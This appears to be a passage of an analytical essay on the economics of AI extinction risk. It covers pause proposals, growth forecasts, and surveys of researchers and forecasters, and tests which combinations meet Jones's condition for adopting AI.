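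Amodei's proposal fits models in which safety needs time to catch up with capability, such as Fudenberg and Koh's. It also takes into account that companies may not wait unless their rivals do. In February, Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, saying it would now do so only if it had a significant lead, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

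Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry does not need to slow down together, and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). By delaying, Meta is acting like the cautious firm in Choi's model, but such caution is enough only if the firm would bear most of the harm. Trump's refusal to slow down makes sense if the risk is small, or if a pause at home would do little to reduce it because other countries would carry on.

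At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom's simplest model comes close to supporting them if it uses their estimate of the risk. At a 99 per cent risk, the model favours waiting 36 years if research removes 1 per cent of the risk each year, and never launching if research doesn't reduce it. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is therefore about how dangerous AI is and how quickly research can make it safer.

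Bostrom warns that a ban could push development into secret military projects, or that a temporary ban could become permanent. He prefers a pause by whichever company is ahead, because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the leading companies are at most a few months ahead. In his main example, that lead would be enough for the first 3.6 months of rapid safety research, but not for the further year he would want if the initial risk were 20 per cent.

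## What current estimates of growth and risk imply

Jones's condition for starting to use AI can also be applied to other estimates of growth and risk. At any level of risk aversion γ, the yearly extinction risk h must be below g/6, where g is the extra growth AI brings and 6 is the value of a year of life.

### How much growth to expect

The best-known low forecast is by Daron Acemoglu, co-author of the model of sector-by-sector adoption. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he multiplies the share of tasks that AI is likely to take over within ten years by the average cost saving on each. He concludes that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 per cent over the decade, or about 0.07 per cent a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that this method no longer works once AI does research itself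 or outperforms people at every task.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper, reports forecasts of US growth by academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The median forecast in each group was 2.5 per cent a year, while governments and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 per cent in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run. The gap of 0.5 to 0.8 points is only a rough guide to AI's effect, because the official forecasts may already include some growth from AI.

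The same people considered a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent by 2050 and the median AI expert expected 5.3 per cent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Under slow progress, the median economist expected 2 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14 per cent. The experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive.

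Even 3.5 per cent may overstate what a typical person would gain. In the rapid scenario, the economists also forecast that by 2050 the share of adults in the labour force will fall from 62.6 to 55 per cent and the richest tenth's share of wealth will rise from 71 to 80 per cent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Jones's condition, however, assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate.

Forecasts of explosive growth make different assumptions about what limits growth. Growiec and Prettner argue that once machines can do all essential work, output can grow as fast as the stock of computing hardware, which has historically grown by 20 to 30 per cent a year. They assume that shortages of energy and other equipment will not slow this growth.

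The next table converts these forecasts into extra growth and divides the result by 6. For the rapid scenario, extra growth means growth above the long-run baseline of 1.7 per cent.

| Forecast | Extra growth, points a year | Highest acceptable yearly extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, productivity only | 0.07 | 0.01% |
| Bottom of McKinsey's range | 0.6 | 0.1% |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 1.8 | 0.3% |
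| AI experts, rapid AI progress | 3.6 | 0.6% |
| Jones, for illustration | 10 | 1.7% |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, AI takeover | 28 | 4.7% |

These limits are somewhat too high because Jones's simple model leaves out the economic growth that would happen without AI. If that growth is 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent, the divisor rises from 6 to 6.5 with log utility and to 9.5 with γ = 2. The rise to 9.5 lowers every limit in the table by more than a third.

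### What AI researchers say about extinction

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading journals or conferences. One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Another wording produced a median of 10 per cent.

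AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to the same question had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. The doubling is less dramatic than it looks, because 51 per cent of respondents across the three versions of the question gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. If a few more had answered 5 per cent, the median would have been lower.

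The mean is the better starting point for a planner who does not know which researcher is right, because it includes the people who expect the worst. If half of the researchers said zero and half said 40 per cent, a planner who trusted them all equally should use 20 per cent. But the mean also gives a lot of weight to a few very high answers, and those answers may be careless.

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. In a discussion of the 2023 results (*Survey of 2,778 AI authors*), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers the case where worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest. The true share giving at least a 10 per cent chance would then be about 20 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the survey.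 The same correction would cut the 51 per cent in the latest survey to 26 per cent and bring the median below 10 per cent.

The bias could also go the other way. AI Impacts thinks its sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. They may expect both more benefit and more harm from AI.

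The wording of survey questions also has a large effect on the answers. In the latest survey, researchers saw a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, although the two questions describe much the same achievement. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the framing of the extinction question. That question includes "disempowerment", which covers futures in which people survive under the control of AI, so the answers are not pure estimates of extinction.

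High estimates of risk do not necessarily lead to support for slowing down. In the latest survey, 34 per cent of respondents were most optimistic about faster global progress over the next five years, 34 per cent about slower progress, and 29 per cent about the current pace. A larger share, 72 per cent, wanted more research on AI safety.

### What professional forecasters say

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 people estimated the chances of various catastrophes by 2100. Some were experts on those dangers, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts the median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause at 6 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters.

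AI accounted for only part of these figures. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the tournament's estimate for extinction from AI at about 3 per cent. That must be the experts' figure, since the superforecasters gave only 1 per cent for all causes combined. The AI researchers' latest median is therefore at least ten times the superforecasters' estimate for AI, although the researchers also counted disempowerment and had no deadline. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

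The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that would kill more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the AI experts' median estimates.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
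|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel also considered much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Superforecasters were therefore no less worried than experts about accidents of this size. The two groups may differ mainly over whether a serious accident could lead to human extinction. Some panel members expected accidents to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of the population.

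IDM also describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. They too counted losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the harm continues every year and can be far larger than that, so forecasts of smaller disasters can't simply replace the 20 per cent belief used there.

### Which combinations pass

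To compare a survey answer with Jones's limit, it has to become a yearly rate. If the chance of extinction over T years is p and the risk is the same every year, then

h = −ln(1 − p)/T

A 10 per cent risk is about 0.11 per cent a year over 100 years, or 0.42 per cent a year over 25 years. The table shows whether each estimate passes Jones's test at three rates of extra growth. The question put to the AI researchers had no date, so the periods for their estimates are assumptions.

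| Estimate | Period | Yearly risk | 0.6 points | 1.8 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 1%, all causes | to 2100 | 0.01% | pass | pass | pass |
| Tournament experts, 3% | to 2100 | 0.04% | pass | pass | pass |
| AI researchers' median, 10% | 100 years | 0.11% | fail | pass | pass |
| AI researchers' median, 10% | 25 years | 0.42% | fail | fail | pass |
| AI researchers' mean, 18.3% | 100 years | 0.20% | fail | pass | pass |
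| AI researchers' mean, 18.3% | 25 years | 0.81% | fail | fail | pass |
| AI researchers' mean, 18.3% | 10 years | 2.0% | fail | fail | fail |

If AI adds 10 percentage points to growth, adopting it is justified unless all of the researchers' mean risk falls within a single decade. If it adds 0.6 points, adoption is justified only under the tournament's risk estimates. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points would justify none of these risks, though the superforecasters' figure is close to the limit and includes dangers unrelated to AI.

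These results assume a yearly risk. If the risk is one-off, the result depends on γ again. In Jones's second model with γ = 2, raising growth from 2 to 2.6, 3.8 or 10 per cent justifies a one-off risk of up to 1.0, 2.3 or 4.9 per cent. The researchers' median of 10 per cent is above all three cutoffs. With log utility, the cutoffs are 4, 11 and 36 per cent, and the median is below the last two.

### Fast growth and danger probably come together

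The table combines every growth forecast with every risk estimate, but many of the combinations are implausible. Jones points out that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the same futures in which it raises living standards most. A forecast that AI will add only 0.07 per cent a year to productivity therefore fits poorly with a high estimate of the risk that it will take over the world.

Suppose explosive growth of 10 percentage points has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and all of the tournament experts' 3 per cent extinction risk lies in that future. The extinction risk if explosive growth happens is then 30 per cent. Spread over the 78 years to 2100, that is 0.46 per cent a year, and the limit is less than four times as high, compared with more than 40 times when the two forecasts are taken separately. If the danger falls within 20 years, the risk is 1.8 per cent a year, which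 is above the limit, so AI fails the test.

The institute's panel gives separate risk estimates for slow and rapid progress, which can be paired with the economists' growth forecasts for similar scenarios. A cautious first step is to count every catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the population as an extinction.

| AI progress | Extra growth over 1.7% | Highest acceptable yearly risk | Yearly risk to 2050 |
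|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.3 points | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Rapid | 1.8 points | 0.3% | 0.21% |

AI narrowly passes in both scenarios. Combining rapid growth with the risk from slow progress would make the limit seem seven times the risk. With ordinary growth and γ = 2, the limit for rapid progress would be 0.19 per cent, and AI would narrowly fail.

However, counting every such catastrophe as extinction exaggerates the loss. By Jones's measure, a catastrophe that killed just over a tenth of the population would be about a tenth as bad as extinction. If that were typical, the rapid scenario would carry a risk equivalent to about a 0.02 per cent chance of extinction a year. The institute's question does not distinguish between extinction and smaller catastrophes.

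### When the danger would come

Answers to the different versions of AI Impacts' question may differ partly because of the deadline. A participant in the discussion *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* notes that one version asked about the next 100 years and others had no time limit, but finds it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away.

The researchers' other answers suggest that the risk falls within a shorter period. If machines have an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, much of the danger could come in the following couple of decades. Spreading the risk evenly over a century would then overstate it now and understate it in those decades. The institute's forecasts for specific dates are less concentrated, and for rapid progress they imply a risk of about 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and 0.1 per cent a year afterwards.

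Some people in the industry expect the danger much sooner. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A 10 per cent chance over a decade is equivalent to 1.05 per cent a year, which would require at least 6.3 percentage points of extra growth. If his estimate is above about 15 per cent, even 10 points would not be enough.

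### Judgments without a track record

Nobody can check these probabilities against past cases, because humanity has never gone extinct, and nobody could confirm a correct forecast of extinction afterwards. The superforecasters have a good record on questions that resolve within a few years. That is some reason to trust how they reason, but little evidence that they can forecast the effects of a technology that does not yet exist. The AI researchers know the technology better, but their research doesn't require them to forecast its effects on the world accurately.

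Estimates also vary greatly with who volunteers them. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 per cent on a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about a half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 per cent or more. Both were interviewed for a series whose makers found participants through their own contacts and admit that the sample is not representative. These people may be right, but averaging their answers would not give the view of the field.

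The average of many guesses can also look more accurate than it is. If the researchers all rely on the same few arguments, surveying a thousand more of them will reduce the sampling error but not any error in those arguments.

### What changes the answer most

Growth forecasts range from 0.07 to 28 percentage points, a factor of about 400, and the acceptable risk varies by the same factor. Choosing different experts changes the estimated risk at least tenfold, as does choosing a 100-year period instead of a 10-year one. The value of a year of life matters little by comparison: using the newer consumption figure from Jones's paper on safety spending lowers it from 6 to about 4.5 years of consumption, which raises every limit on acceptable risk by a third.

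AI's medical benefits matter most if it adds only modestly to growth. For a selfish person, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly death rate offsets an equal rise in extinction risk. That doubles the extinction risk the person would accept from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent if AI adds 0.6 points to growth, but raises it only from 1.7 to 1.8 per cent if AI adds 10 points.

Because the condition compares growth with risk, halving the risk strengthens the case for AI as much as doubling the extra growth. If AI adds 1.8 percentage points of growth, the researchers' median risk estimate meets the condition only if the risk is spread over more than about 35 years. AI Impacts could reduce this uncertainty by asking researchers to estimate the risk of extinction alone by 2050, under both slow and rapid progress.
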